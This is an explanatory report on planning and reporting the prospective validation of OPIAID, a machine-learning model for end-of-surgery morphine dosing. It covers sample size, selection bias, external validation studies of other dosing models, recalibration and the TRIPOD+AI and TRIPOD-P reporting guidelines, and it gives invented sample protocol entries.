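The investigators first freeze the model and the software that collects its inputs from the hospital's record system, but they cannot prevent changes to the record system. If an update halfway through the study changes the unit used to report a blood result, the model's recommendations may shift suddenly. The investigators should log the date of the update and analyse the periods before and after it separately, because the same shift would have happened in real use.

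Before the first patient enters the study, the investigators also decide who is eligible, which outcomes count, when staff will measure them, and when the model will run. The model's timing is easy to overlook, but it has to produce an end-of-surgery recommendation before the anaesthetist gives the dose, so it might run when the surgeon starts closing the wound. The investigators store each recommendation with its time and a copy of the model's inputs so they can check afterwards that the model used no data entered after it ran.

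The model will sometimes fail to produce a dose, or will produce one only after filling in a missing value. The investigators should record every such case and keep it in the analysis. Suppose the model gives no recommendation for 40 of 656 patients, and 400 of its other 616 recommendations are within 2 mg of the reference dose. Those 400 are 65% of the recommendations but only 61% of the patients. If most of the 40 were emergency patients with little in their records, the model also failed in the cases where an anaesthetist might most have wanted help.

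The nurses who score pain should not know the recommendation either. A nurse who knew the model would have given more morphine might ask about pain more insistently. The study can affect care even when the model's recommendations stay hidden. If a researcher asks about pain as soon as a patient arrives in recovery, when a busy nurse would have waited 15 minutes, the patient may get a rescue dose earlier than usual.

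Silent running is an easy way to find serious faults before they can harm patients. If one of the first 50 recommendations is 40 mg of morphine for a frail 85-year-old, the investigators can stop and look for the cause. But correcting the fault creates a new version of the model. The investigators can rerun that version on the stored inputs of the first 50 patients, but because its developers have now seen those patients, the formal test has to start again with the next patient.

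### What OPIAID will collect from its patients

Karlsen and colleagues plan to recruit 656 patients at several hospitals, while Andersen and colleagues give the planned number as 700 for the same study. The study is open to adults who have planned or acute surgery under general anaesthesia, need an opioid at the end of surgery and then go to the post-anaesthesia care unit (PACU). It excludes patients if a spinal, epidural or nerve block relieves all their pain.

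These criteria make eligibility depend partly on the clinician's judgment. If the anaesthetist decides to give a patient no opioid at the end of surgery, that patient does not enter the study, so the study cannot test whether the model identifies patients who need none. In real use, an anaesthetist might well consult the model before making that decision.

Patients rate their pain at rest from 0 to 10 when they arrive in the PACU, before each opioid dose there, and when they leave. The study defines adverse events as follows.

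| Event | Definition |
|---|---|
| Nausea | None, mild, moderate or severe |
| Vomiting, dizziness, confusion, hallucinations | Yes or no |
| Sedation | Alert, responds to voice, responds to pain, or unresponsive |
| Itching | The patient complains of it or needs an antihistamine |
| Urinary retention | The patient complains of being unable to urinate, or has trouble doing so with at least 200 ml in the bladder on ultrasound |
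| Slowed breathing | Use of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioids; or, for at least 10 minutes, fewer than 10 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 90%, if the nurse thinks an opioid may be responsible |
| Rescue medication | Use of naloxone or a drug against nausea |

Definitions like these are the main advantage of collecting data prospectively. In an old record, a blank next to "itching" may mean either that the patient had none or that nobody asked. If staff ask every patient the same questions at set times, a "no" means that the patient was asked and reported none. Staff can also collect information that routine records lack, for example by asking patients on the day after surgery to rate how badly pain and ORADEs affected their recovery.

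The rules that calculate the reference dose use pain, ORADEs and rescue doses from the first two hours after surgery, but a patient who leaves the PACU after one hour has no scheduled pain score for the second hour. A patient who receives two rescue doses also has four pain scores, compared with two for a patient who receives none, so an analysis based on the highest score would make the first patient look worse partly because staff asked more often. Nurses who know the dose may also be quicker to blame morphine for slow breathing after 20 mg than after 5 mg, which could exaggerate the effect of large doses.

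Karlsen and colleagues will first use these data to compare the two finalist models on reliability, agreement and calibration, and the better one will become the OPIAID algorithm for this phase of care. They will then use the same data to compare how close the algorithm's doses and the clinicians' doses come to the calculated optimal dose. This comparison favours the clinicians because the calculation of the optimal dose starts from the dose the clinician gave.

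### How much 656 patients can establish

The preprint gives no calculation behind its figure of 700, but it is possible to work out what a study of either size could show. If the differences between the recommended and reference doses have a standard deviation s, the 95% margin of error for the average difference, or bias, among n patients is

margin = 1.96 × s / √n

With s = 5 mg, the margin is ±0.38 mg for 656 patients and ±0.37 mg for 700, so the discrepancy between the two plans hardly matters. Both plans are far more precise than a bias estimate needs to be. If 2 mg is the smallest difference that matters, 24 patients would be enough to estimate the bias to within 2 mg.

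The average error can be estimated precisely even when the errors for individual patients are large. With the same standard deviation and no bias, the limits of agreement are −9.8 and +9.8 mg. The study would estimate each limit to within about 0.65 mg, so it could show with high confidence that the model is right on average but wrong by almost 10 mg for some patients.

The margin also widens in smaller groups. If one patient in ten is frail, the study will include about 66 frail patients, and the margin for the model's bias in that group will be ±1.2 mg. If 20 of them also have chronic pain, the margin for those 20 will be ±2.2 mg, which is larger than the difference that matters.

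Patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another, which reduces the information further. Suppose four hospitals contribute 164 patients each, and 2% of the variation in error is between hospitals. For a conclusion about hospitals in general, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (164 − 1) × 0.02 = 4.26. The 656 patients provide as much information as about 154 independent patients, and the margin for the overall bias doubles to ±0.79 mg. Recruiting the same number of patients from more hospitals would reduce this loss.

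Testing predictions of adverse events requires more patients than testing predictions of a dose. The study will reach the usual minimum of 100 events only if the event affects at least 15% of its patients. Moderate pain should be that common, and nausea may be. For an event that affects 30% of patients, an ROC AUC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about ±0.04. If slow breathing affects 1% of patients, the study would include about seven cases and the margin would be about ±0.21, too wide to distinguish an excellent model from one little better than chance.

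#### When nobody comes to harm

Even if none of the 656 patients stops breathing, the true risk could still be above zero. If the risk is p, the chance of seeing no case among 656 patients is (1 − p)^656. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.46%, or 1 in 220, so the study cannot rule out risks below that. At a risk of 0.46%, a group of hospitals that treats 20,000 such patients a year would see about 91 cases.

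Even this limit applies to the clinicians' doses, because no patient in the study receives a dose on the model's recommendation. If no patient came to harm, that would show that the anaesthetists were careful. The investigators could look separately at patients who happened to receive roughly what the model recommended. If there were 262 of them, or 40%, and none came to harm, the upper limit for that group would be 1.1%. But the risk of introducing the model lies mostly with the other patients, for whom the model and the anaesthetist disagreed.

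### Choosing the winner and judging it on the same patients

OPIAID will use the same group of patients to choose between its final two models and to estimate how well the chosen one performs. On average, this will make the chosen model look slightly better than it is, as also happens when the best of eight models is picked by its score on a test set.

Choosing the better of two candidates by mean absolute error makes that error look only slightly smaller than it is. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mg, the mean absolute error is about 4 mg, and an estimate from 656 patients has a standard error of 0.12 mg. If both finalists are equally good and their scores vary independently, the lower score will on average be 0.56 standard errors, or 0.07 mg, below the true value. The scores will probably rise and fall together because both models are tested on the same patients.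 With a correlation of 0.8, the bias shrinks to 0.03 mg, too little for a clinician to notice. For slow breathing, the ROC AUC would have a standard error of about 0.11, so choosing by that score could inflate it by up to 0.06, but it would be too imprecise to rely on anyway.

The greater danger is that the investigators can define the winner in several ways. The model with the highest reliability, which usually means the share of the variation in a set of measurements that reflects real differences between patients, may not have the best agreement or calibration. One finalist could also have smaller errors while the other has a better calibration slope. If the investigators choose the deciding measure after seeing the results, each model effectively gets several chances to win. They can prevent this by naming that measure beforehand and setting a rule for near-ties, such as choosing the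 simpler model if the mean absolute errors differ by less than 0.5 mg.

The group could remove the remaining selection bias in several ways. It could pick the winner on old records and use the new patients only to measure its performance. It could use the first 200 patients to choose and the other 456 to judge, but this would widen the margin of error for dosing bias from ±0.38 to ±0.46 mg. Or it could use the bootstrap, choosing a winner afresh in each resample and measuring how much that winner's score drops in the full group. With only two finalists, the reduction in selection bias from splitting the patients probably wouldn't justify the loss of precision. Publishing full results for both models, with a bootstrap correction, would be enough, and the later trial against standard care will provide new patients anyway.

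### Later patients, other hospitals and other settings

A model can fail on new patients for different reasons, and the choice of patients determines which reasons a study can detect. Temporal validation uses later patients at the hospitals that supplied the development data. It can show changes in practice, such as surgeons using more local anaesthetic. Geographical validation uses other hospitals, where dosing habits, staffing and record systems may differ. Testing in another setting goes further, for example by taking a model from university hospitals to day surgery clinics, or from one country to another.

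OPIAID's new patients will all be treated later than those in its database, which ends in 2023. If the new patients come from hospitals in the same two Danish regions, the study will be mainly a temporal validation, because the record system and many of the clinicians will be the same. Good results would then support using the model in those regions, but a hospital elsewhere, such as in Aarhus or Malmö, would need its own test.

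There is little evidence on how well opioid models transfer. Sunde and colleagues found only limited external validation among the prediction models they reviewed. Studies of other drugs, and one study of opioid use after discharge, give some idea of what to expect.

#### Warfarin in Uganda and South Africa

Asiimwe, Blockman and colleagues combined both kinds of test in an older study, *Stable warfarin dose prediction in sub‐Saharan African patients* (2021). They trained 21 types of model on 364 patients from eight clinics and hospital departments in the two countries. They then tested the models on 270 patients recruited later, 164 from the same eight sites and 106 from four new ones in South Africa.

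One method, bagged trees, had an average error of 2.3 mg a week on its training patients and 14.7 mg on the new ones. Most of that increase must be overfitting, because other models had much larger errors on the training patients but got only slightly worse on the new ones. The random forest's error rose from 10.6 to 12.1 mg, which was the lowest error of the 21 models on the new patients. Ordinary linear regression had an error of 13.0 mg.

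The researchers also tested the usual local practice of starting everyone on 35 mg a week. This fixed dose had an average error of 11.9 mg, lower than that of any of the 21 models. A simpler dosing formula that the researchers had earlier developed for clinics had an error of 12.6 mg and came within 20% of the right dose for 43% of patients, compared with 50% for the fixed dose. The formula did no better than the fixed dose on either measure, though neither difference was statistically significant.

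Asiimwe and colleagues defend the formula by arguing that dosing formulas are meant to help the minority of patients who need unusually large or small doses. The formula had reduced the share of patients at risk of a badly wrong dose by eight percentage points in the group used to develop it and by 12 points in an international group. The new group had fewer patients who needed unusual doses, so there was less to gain. This argument is reasonable, and any comparison by average error would miss it. But in the new group the share of patients at low risk was almost the same with either method (69.3% with the formula and 68.9% with the fixed dose). The formula reduced the share at high risk of too little warfarin from 20.0% to 16.3% but raised the share at high risk of too much from 11.1% to 14.4%.

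The study reports only combined results for the 270 patients, so readers cannot tell whether the models did worse on later patients at the old sites or on patients at the new sites. The random forest's error of 12.1 mg could be 12.1 mg in both groups, or 11.0 mg at the old sites and 13.7 mg at the new ones. A clinic outside the study would want to know which is true. OPIAID can avoid this problem by publishing results for each hospital.

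#### Opioid use after discharge

*Predicting opioid consumption after surgical discharge* tested its model on 826 patients from two hospitals in Newcastle, Australia. The ROC AUC was 0.77, down from 0.84 in the internal test. The Newcastle patients had their operations in 2019 and 2020, at least two years before the patients in the development data, so the test shows how the model performed in a different place but not on later patients. It also covered a narrower range of surgery, with no orthopaedic operations.

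The model also tended to underestimate how many patients would take opioids. In Newcastle, 34.4% did so, compared with 23.8% in the development data, which came from 25 countries. The published figures suggest that this happened because the final model does not use the country as an input. In the development data, 42% of patients in high-income countries such as Australia took opioids after discharge, compared with 9% in low- and middle-income countries, and the model's predictions reflect a mixture of the two.

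The Brier score (lower is better) rose from 0.13 in the internal test to 0.19 in Newcastle. Part of this increase comes from the higher rate of opioid use, which makes outcomes harder to predict. Predicting the average risk for every patient would have scored 0.18 in the development data and 0.23 in Newcastle. The model improved on that by about 28% in the internal test and 16% in Newcastle, so its advantage shrank by over a third.

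The loss would affect patients if doctors withheld prescriptions from everyone with a predicted risk below 50%. In the internal test, 17% of patients below that threshold took opioids after going home, compared with 28% in Newcastle. Most of them took little, but a doctor in Newcastle who relied on the internal figure would underestimate how many patients would need the drug.

#### Tacrolimus

Transplant doctors have been testing other people's dosing models the longest. *Analytical Models to Optimize Tacrolimus Dosing in Solid Organ Transplantation* reports that, of 115 studies, only ten were externally validated and 101 were retrospective, and that the median study had 66 patients. One group tested ten published models on Thai kidney recipients and found three acceptable. Another tested 17 models on heart recipients who were also taking azole antifungals, which slow the breakdown of tacrolimus.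 All 17 predicted drug levels that were too low, so a doctor who followed them would have given too much tacrolimus. According to the review, success in one new population does not guarantee success in the next.

Those failures with antifungals are a good reason to test models on patients whose other treatments differ. If a hospital's patients rarely take a drug that interacts with the one under study, even a large validation there will not reveal the problem.

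*Mechanism‐informed machine learning for individualized tacrolimus dose adjustment* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with the same internal score can perform very differently at another hospital. The researchers used 4,311 blood levels from 1,624 kidney recipients at the University of Michigan Hospital to predict each patient's next level in the first week after transplant. They built two versions of a neural network and two of a gradient boosting model. One version of each predicted the level directly. The other estimated how the patient's body handled the drug and put the result into a standard equation, in which the level is proportional to the dose. They then ran all four models, unchanged, on 611 levels from 164 patients at a hospital in Boston, along with a conventional pharmacokinetic model.

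| Model | R², Michigan | R², Boston | Average percentage error, Michigan | Average percentage error, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with equation | 0.537 | 0.397 | +4.8% | −3.2% |
| Gradient boosting with equation | 0.532 | 0.411 | +6.1% | −4.2% |
| Neural network alone | 0.534 | 0.322 | +5.1% | −8.7% |
| Gradient boosting alone | 0.527 | 0.279 | +4.5% | −13.9% |
| Conventional pharmacokinetic model | 0.450 | 0.211 | +13.7% | +6.2% |

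The four learning models performed almost identically in Michigan, but in Boston the two with the equation did clearly better than the two without it. On average, all four predicted levels that were too high in Michigan and too low in Boston, and this shift was largest for gradient boosting without the equation.

Yu and colleagues looked for the cause by varying the dose and watching the predictions. Without the equation, the gradient boosting model's predicted level rose in irregular steps, and doubling the dose did not always raise the neural network's prediction as it should. OPIAID's investigators could run the same check on each patient during silent running by entering every dose from 5 to 20 mg and plotting the predicted pain and ORADEs. Several of OPIAID's candidate models, including gradient boosting and random forests, also predict in steps. If predicted pain jumps up between 11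 and 12 mg for no medical reason, the recommended dose may depend on that jump.

R² fell in Boston because the measured levels varied less there than in Michigan, which left less variation to explain. The neural network with the equation had a slightly smaller typical error in Boston (an RMSE of 2.5 against 2.8 ng/mL), and about 74% of its predictions were within 30% of the measured level at both hospitals. Calculating the standard deviation of the levels from R² and RMSE gives about 3.2 ng/mL in Boston and 4.1 in Michigan. The paper's table of patient characteristics gives 2.3 for Boston, which would make R² negative, so that figure may describe something else, such as each patient's average. Reliability, one of OPIAID's three criteria, can also fall when patients are more alike, even if the model's errors stay the same.

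The researchers also compared the network's recommendations with the doses that Michigan doctors gave. When the dose was within the recommended range, 51.3% of the next blood levels were on target, compared with 23.4% when it was outside. This comparison mostly measures how accurate the model's predictions are, because a dose is within the recommended range when the model expects it to produce a level on target. It cannot show what would have happened to the other patients if their doctors had followed the model.

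Local policy is another obstacle. The recommendations were based on the Michigan hospital's target of 8 to 12 ng/mL, while the average level in Boston was 6.7 ng/mL. If Boston's doctors were aiming lower on purpose, a model with Michigan's target would recommend larger doses for most of their patients, even if its predictions were accurate.

A study needs many hospitals to measure how much a model's performance varies between them. *Multicenter Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Surgical Transfusion Risk* tested a public model that predicts whether a patient will need red blood cells during surgery, using all eligible operations at 45 American hospitals in 2020 and 2021. The study was retrospective, which made that scale practical. A dosing project could combine the two designs, using old records from many hospitals to measure the variation and running the model silently at a few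 to check that it works on live data.

### Recalibration, and why an updated model needs fresh patients

If a model ranks patients well at a new hospital but its predictions are too low or too high, the investigators can often correct it without retraining. For a predicted risk p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the usual correction is

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

The investigators estimate a and b from local patients. Changing a alone moves all the risks up or down, and changing b spreads them out or brings them closer together. In Newcastle, the odds of taking opioids were about 1.7 times as high as in the development data. If that difference applied equally to every type of patient, multiplying all the predicted odds by 1.7 would correct it. A predicted risk of 20% would become 30%, and one of 50% would become 63%. Patients whose original risk was 37% would reach the 50% threshold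 for a prescription, but the ROC AUC would still be 0.77.

A straight-line formula, new value = a + b × old value, can correct a predicted dose or drug level. For the earlier example of a model that recommends 6 mg instead of 9 and 18 mg instead of 15, the corrected dose is 6 + 0.5 × the old dose. For OPIAID, this correction would tend to pull the recommendations towards local habits, because the reference dose stays close to what the clinicians gave.

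Correcting the predicted outcomes instead of the dose avoids that problem but may not change the recommendation. If a hospital's patients report one point more pain than the model predicts at every dose, adding a point to the predictions lowers the utility of every dose equally, and the best dose stays the same. The correction can improve the recommendation only if it changes how steeply predicted pain falls or predicted ORADEs rise as the dose increases. Each patient in the study receives only one end-of-surgery dose, so estimating that steepness requires comparing patients who received different doses, with the same risk of hidden confounding as in the old records.

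The investigators cannot show that a correction worked by testing it on the same patients they used to estimate it. If the recommendations are 1.5 mg too high on average among 656 patients, subtracting 1.5 mg reduces the bias in that group to zero, whether or not it would do so in the next group. When the correction involves estimating only one or two numbers, testing it on the same patients makes the model look only slightly better than it is, and a bootstrap can measure the difference. Retraining a model with 50 variables on 656 patients would carry a much greater risk of overfitting. In either case, the investigators cannot tell from the original patients whether the cause of the error was temporary, such as a shortage of recovery nurses that winter, or whether the updated software works on live data.

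The simplest way to get new patients is to keep running the corrected model silently at the same hospitals while staff continue to record pain and ORADEs on the same schedule. With a standard deviation of 5 mg, estimating the remaining bias to within 0.5 mg would take about 384 more patients.

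## Writing the protocol and report under TRIPOD-P and TRIPOD+AI

Investigators who already know how their 656 patients fared can make a model look better without changing it. They can leave out patients with few pain scores, accept errors of up to 3 mg instead of 2 mg, or emphasise calibration instead of average error. If two finalist models are equally good and the investigators compare them on five unrelated measures, the model they prefer has a 97% chance of coming out ahead on at least one. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing protocols in advance to avoid such "performance hacking".

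A protocol sets out the patients, measures and analyses before the investigators have any results. The report describes what they did and found, and readers can compare the two to find any changes. For prediction models, the TRIPOD+AI guideline covers the report, and TRIPOD-P will cover the protocol once its developers finish it.

### Disclosure and design

A reporting guideline lists the information that authors should include. TRIPOD+AI, which replaced a 2015 checklist, has 27 main items, from the title to the next steps for research. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, warns on its *TRIPOD + AI statement* page that such guidelines are not tools for designing a study or judging its quality.

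A study can therefore comply with an item by reporting a weakness. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026), an external validation in heart transplantation, includes a completed TRIPOD+AI checklist. Its entry for the study protocol is "None", which complies because the item lets authors state that they did not prepare one. The entry is still useful because readers then know they cannot check whether the analysis changed along the way. The entry on how users should handle poor or missing inputs is also "None", which is less helpful to a hospital that wants to use the model.

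The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) marks each item as applying to studies that develop a model, studies that evaluate one, or both. The items on how developers divided their data and how users should handle missing inputs apply only to development studies. A group that never fully reported how it built its model could therefore publish a thorough external validation without either detail and still comply with the checklist.

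A guideline for protocols can do more good than one for reports, because researchers use it while they can still change the study. A researcher who has to state the sample size may discover, before recruiting anyone, that the study is too small. Such guidelines already exist for randomised trials (SPIRIT) and systematic reviews (PRISMA-P).

### The status of TRIPOD-P

The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* lists TRIPOD-P, a planned guideline for protocols of studies that develop or validate prediction models using regression or machine learning. Its developers registered it on 9 March 2022. They intended to review published protocols, survey experts, hold a consensus meeting and publish the guideline at the end of 2022.

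In August 2023, Dhiman, Whittle and colleagues described the project in a two-page letter, *The TRIPOD-P reporting guideline for improving the integrity and transparency*. In April 2026, the EQUATOR Network's *Blog Archives* listed three published TRIPOD extensions (for large language models, systematic reviews, and data from several hospitals or other clusters) but not TRIPOD-P. On 5 August 2026, the network's register still listed TRIPOD-P as under development. No final checklist appears to have been published, about four years after the planned date.

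Authors who need help with a protocol can also follow the methods items of TRIPOD+AI, writing in the future tense. *Guidelines for study protocols describing predefined validations of prediction models* (2024) covers a narrower set of studies, in which investigators fix the model and the analysis before they test the model, as OPIAID's investigators plan to do. The register has listed a template called AI4HM since August 2026. Its developers argue that existing protocol templates for observational drug studies suit a single test of a hypothesis and do not address the repeated rounds of development in machine learning.

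### OPIAID's two claims

In their August 2025 preprint, Andersen and colleagues write that their external validation protocol "adheres to the TRIPOD-P guideline". Elsewhere in the preprint, they recommend that any validation follow TRIPOD, and cite the TRIPOD+AI paper. In the journal protocol, dated July 2025, Karlsen and colleagues say the study adheres to TRIPOD+AI.

Nobody outside the group can check the first claim, because there is no published TRIPOD-P checklist to compare the protocol with. The group may have worked from a draft or from the 2023 letter, or may have used the name loosely to mean that it applied TRIPOD+AI to a protocol. A reader can reasonably conclude from the claim and the published protocol that the group meant to plan the study openly. But the claim doesn't show that the protocol contains any particular detail, such as a rule for missing inputs, and it is no evidence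 that the design is sound.

Readers can check only part of the TRIPOD+AI claim until the study is finished, because the items on results and interpretation cannot be completed yet. The discrepancy is probably a slip in wording and would matter little on its own, but the two documents also differ on the number of patients and how the finalists are chosen. TRIPOD+AI requires authors to summarise notable deviations from the protocol and give reasons, so the final report will have to make clear which document was the protocol.

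### Sample entries for a dosing protocol

The entries below are invented for a morphine model like OPIAID's and follow the expanded checklist. The first requirement is to name the target population, the decision, the users and when in a patient's care they would use the model.

> *Intended use.* The model suggests a single dose of intravenous morphine, in milligrams, for adults near the end of surgery under general anaesthesia. Nurse anaesthetists and anaesthesiologists would see the suggestion when the surgeon starts closing the wound, and would remain responsible for the dose. During this study, nobody treating the patient sees the suggestion.

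"Supports opioid treatment around surgery" would be too vague a statement of the model's purpose. If the model turned out to be accurate only for gallbladder removal, the investigators could claim afterwards that they had intended it only for that operation.

The entry on participants covers the hospitals, the eligibility criteria and any treatments that could affect the outcome. OPIAID's criteria exclude patients whose anaesthetist decides to give no opioid at the end of surgery. Enrolling patients before that decision would keep this group in the study.

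> *Participants.* Four hospitals will enrol consecutive adults before planned or acute surgery under general anaesthesia, if staff expect them to go to the PACU. Patients who receive no opioid at the end of surgery stay in the study, with the clinician's dose recorded as 0 mg. The study excludes patients whose spinal, epidural or nerve block relieves all their pain. Staff will record every injection of local anaesthetic and the time of every rescue dose.

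Each predictor needs a definition, a unit and a measurement time no later than when clinicians would use the model.

> *Predictors.* The software will read all inputs once, when the surgeon starts closing the wound, and will use only values already in the record. Blood pressure is the latest reading from the previous 10 minutes. The type of surgery is the scheduled procedure, even if someone corrects the code later. An appendix lists the unit, source and permitted range of every input.

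The requirements for the outcome include its definition, its timing and any steps to keep assessors unaware of the predictors. Timing matters because patients may receive rescue doses. If a patient has a pain score of 7 on arrival, receives a 5 mg rescue dose of morphine and scores 3 an hour later, the last score alone would wrongly suggest that the patient was comfortable after the original dose.

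> *Outcome.* The pain outcome is the highest score at rest in the first two hours after arrival in the PACU. Nurses will ask for a score on arrival, after 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and before each rescue dose, even if the patient has moved to a ward. They will not know the model's suggestion, but they will know which dose the patient received because they need this for safe care.

Authors may also have to confirm that they did not use a predictor to define the outcome. OPIAID's reference dose could have this problem because its rules contain extra steps for fentanyl doses given during the operation. If the model also uses those doses as an input, its recommendation and the reference dose will agree partly because both depend on the same numbers.

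For sample size, the protocol should include every figure that went into the calculation, so that readers can repeat it. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) deals with one such calculation, the number of patients needed to estimate an ROC AUC precisely. By a standard approximation, it might look like this:

> *Sample size.* The investigators expect 30% of patients to have at least moderate pain. If the model's ROC AUC for this outcome is 0.75, a 95% margin of error of ±0.05 requires 495 patients. The study will enrol 550, to allow for missing pain scores in 10%.

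If only 15% of patients had such pain, the same margin would require about 890 patients. An investigator unsure of the 30% should base the calculation on a lower figure or plan to check the rate partway through.

The entry on missing data has to cover both the study's analysis and the model's use in practice. Statisticians often recommend multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values estimated from the patient's other data. Those data usually include the outcome, which is not yet known when the software is used in an operating theatre. A validation that fills in missing inputs this way would therefore test a procedure that no hospital could use.

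> *Missing data.* If age or weight is missing, the software will give no dose, and the analysis will count this as a failure. For any other missing input, the software will use the median from the training records, which is stored with the model. The analysis will use multiple imputation only for missing pain scores and adverse events.

A protocol for the development stage must also describe how the data are divided. The checklist requires authors to confirm that no patient's records are in more than one portion, or to explain how they handled any overlap.

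> *Partitioning.* A program will randomly assign patients to training (80%), test (15%) and retention (5%) sets, keeping all of a patient's operations in the same set. A data manager outside the development team will hold the retention set. The developers will run the frozen model on it once and report the result, whatever it is.

Authors must name all their performance measures, with discrimination and calibration as the expected minimum, and explain how they will compare models. For OPIAID, this includes the rule for choosing between the final two models.

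> *Performance.* We will select the finalist with the smaller mean absolute difference from the reference dose, or the simpler model if these mean differences are less than 0.5 mg apart. For both models, we will also report the bias, the calibration slope, and the shares of doses within 2 mg of the reference and more than 2 mg above it. For predicted pain and vomiting, we will report the ROC AUC, a smoothed calibration curve and net benefit. All estimates will have 95% confidence intervals.

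In the checklist, fairness means that a model does not discriminate against people because of characteristics such as age, sex or race. For a dosing model, investigators should look at who receives too much or too little of the drug.

> *Fairness.* The investigators will report the bias in dose separately by sex, age group, hospital and need for an interpreter. They will look for the cause of any difference of more than 2 mg between groups.

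If 5% of 656 patients needed an interpreter, there would be about 33 of them. With a standard deviation of 5 mg, the difference between the model's bias for these patients and its bias for everyone else would have a margin of about ±1.8 mg, so the study could detect only a large difference. It could miss even a large one if nurses record less pain for patients whose language they do not speak, because the reference dose for those patients would be too low and a model that underdoses them would look accurate. A separate checklist item covers whether staff assess the outcome in the same way for every group.

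The last of these entries identifies exactly what the investigators tested.

> *Versions and code.* The study tests version 1.0 of the model. A public archive will hold the trained model, the preprocessing values, the weights for pain and adverse events, the program that calculates the reference dose, the analysis code and the version number of every software package. It will also include 20 invented patients with their correct doses, so that others can check their installation. Patients' records will stay in the hospitals' secure system. Any change creates a new version, and we will analyse it separately in the report.

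The invented patients would expose errors like the missing logarithm in the fertility-drug formula within minutes. In *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026) describe a planned TRIPOD extension with more detailed guidance on code that prepares data and builds or evaluates models. They will first review how published studies report whether their code is available, then consult experts and write the checklist. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026), a review tied to the same project, includes only models that estimate the probability of an outcome, so it would cover OPIAID's predictions of vomiting but not the step that turns predictions into a dose.

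### What a dosing protocol needs beyond TRIPOD+AI

TRIPOD+AI is for models that estimate the probability that a patient has a condition or will develop one. A dosing model also has to predict what would happen under doses the patient did not receive. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Protocol for the development of a reporting guideline*, describe the common mistake of changing one input to an ordinary prediction model and treating the new prediction as the effect of an intervention. They proposed a guideline called PRECOG (Prediction of Counterfactuals Guideline) for models that use observational data to predict what would happen under different interventions.

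PRECOG would require authors to state and justify their causal assumptions. Xu and colleagues also expected it to emphasize testing models in populations unlike the training data more heavily, and to add measures such as the "precision estimation of heterogeneous effects". This measure compares the predicted effect of a treatment on each patient with the true effect. If a model predicts that an extra 5 mg will lower a patient's pain by 2 points and the true reduction is 1.5, the error is half a point. Investigators can calculate the measure only for simulated patients.

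The developers registered PRECOG in March 2022 and planned to publish it by 2023, but the EQUATOR Network still listed it as under development in August 2026. The same register includes a June 2026 project for individualised decision models that combine benefits, risks, costs and patients' preferences. That project could eventually help authors report how they chose weights for pain and adverse events, although it covers only models for a single disease.

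Until such guidelines exist, researchers writing a dosing protocol have to write the extra entries themselves. The entry on causal assumptions should name the most likely ways they could be false, because readers can't check a general statement that there are no hidden confounders.

> *Causal assumptions.* The model assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of dose did not depend on anything else that affects pain or adverse events. The most likely exceptions are severe pain after an earlier operation, frailty and unrecorded local anaesthetic. Staff will record all three for the new patients. The investigators will estimate the effect of an extra 5 mg on pain with and without adjustment for these factors, and will report a difference of more than half a point between the two estimates as evidence against the assumption.

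The rules for the reference dose need enough detail for a stranger to calculate the dose from a patient's record. The preprint by Andersen and colleagues gives one adjustment, 2 mg for moderate pain. The other figures in this example are made up.

> To calculate the reference dose, we start with the morphine given in the last 30 minutes of surgery. We add 2 mg if the highest pain score in the first two hours was 4 to 6, or 4 mg if it was 7 or more. We then add half of any rescue dose, and subtract 2 mg for vomiting and 4 mg for slowed breathing. If the result is negative, we use zero.

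These rules can still be read in more than one way. Suppose a patient received 10 mg, had a highest score of 7, needed 5 mg of rescue morphine and vomited. Read literally, the rules give 10 + 4 + 2.5 − 2 = 14.5 mg. A programmer might reasonably think that the 4 mg and the 2.5 mg correct for the same pain, add only the larger, and get 12 mg. The 2.5 mg difference exceeds the 2 mg that Danish researchers treated as the smallest relevant difference in dose. To catch such ambiguities before the study starts, the investigators could have two people program the rules independently and compare their results on 50 old records.

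The protocol should also commit the investigators to a decision. Without thresholds, almost any result can justify "further research", including a live trial.

> *Thresholds.* This version will go forward to a live trial only if it gives a dose for at least 95% of patients, if at least 70% of its doses are within 2 mg of the reference dose, and if the upper 95% confidence limit for the share of doses more than 5 mg too high is below 5%.

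The percentages are invented, and real investigators would have to defend theirs on clinical grounds. The protocol should also name the method for calculating the confidence interval, because that choice can affect whether the model passes. With 656 patients, the simplest formula would let the model pass with up to 23 doses that were more than 5 mg too high. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small percentages, would allow only 21. A live study would need its own protocol, covered by other guidelines (SPIRIT-AI for trials and DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluation).

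### Whether protocols improve studies

Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction model protocols indicate better adherence to recommended guidelines*, reviewed protocols from the first half of 2022. They screened 2,380 records and found 30 that met their criteria. Twenty-eight included plans to develop a model and six to validate one. Sixteen gave details of the study's registration in a public register.

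The protocols included a planned sample size for 93% of the development analyses but only 67% (four of six) of the validation analyses, and the paper's summary of required sample sizes has numbers for only three validation analyses. Nineteen protocols included plans to assess calibration, and five included plans for a decision curve analysis. Twenty-one included plans to use data from several hospitals or studies, but only seven of these described how the analysis would account for the grouping. OPIAID's investigators will also need a way to account for grouping in their data.

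Dhiman and colleagues compared these figures with an earlier review of published machine-learning models, in which only 18% of studies reported a sample size and 13% reported calibration. They infer that writing a protocol probably leads to better studies and reports.

The comparison is weak evidence for that. It compares what some researchers planned with what others reported, and researchers do not always carry out their plans. The earlier review also covered only machine learning, whereas many of the 30 protocols planned to use regression, which has better-established methods for calculating sample size. The authors acknowledge that people who publish protocols probably know more than most about good methods. A careful team may both write a protocol and calculate a sample size, and the difference would then be due to the team's skill rather than the protocol.

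Following the 30 studies to publication and comparing each report with its protocol would be more informative, because it would show how often researchers kept to their plans. Testing whether writing a protocol improves a study would also require a comparison with similar teams that had not written one. Even if it makes no difference to the study, a protocol is still worth publishing because readers need it to detect changes in the analysis.

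### Judging the risk of bias

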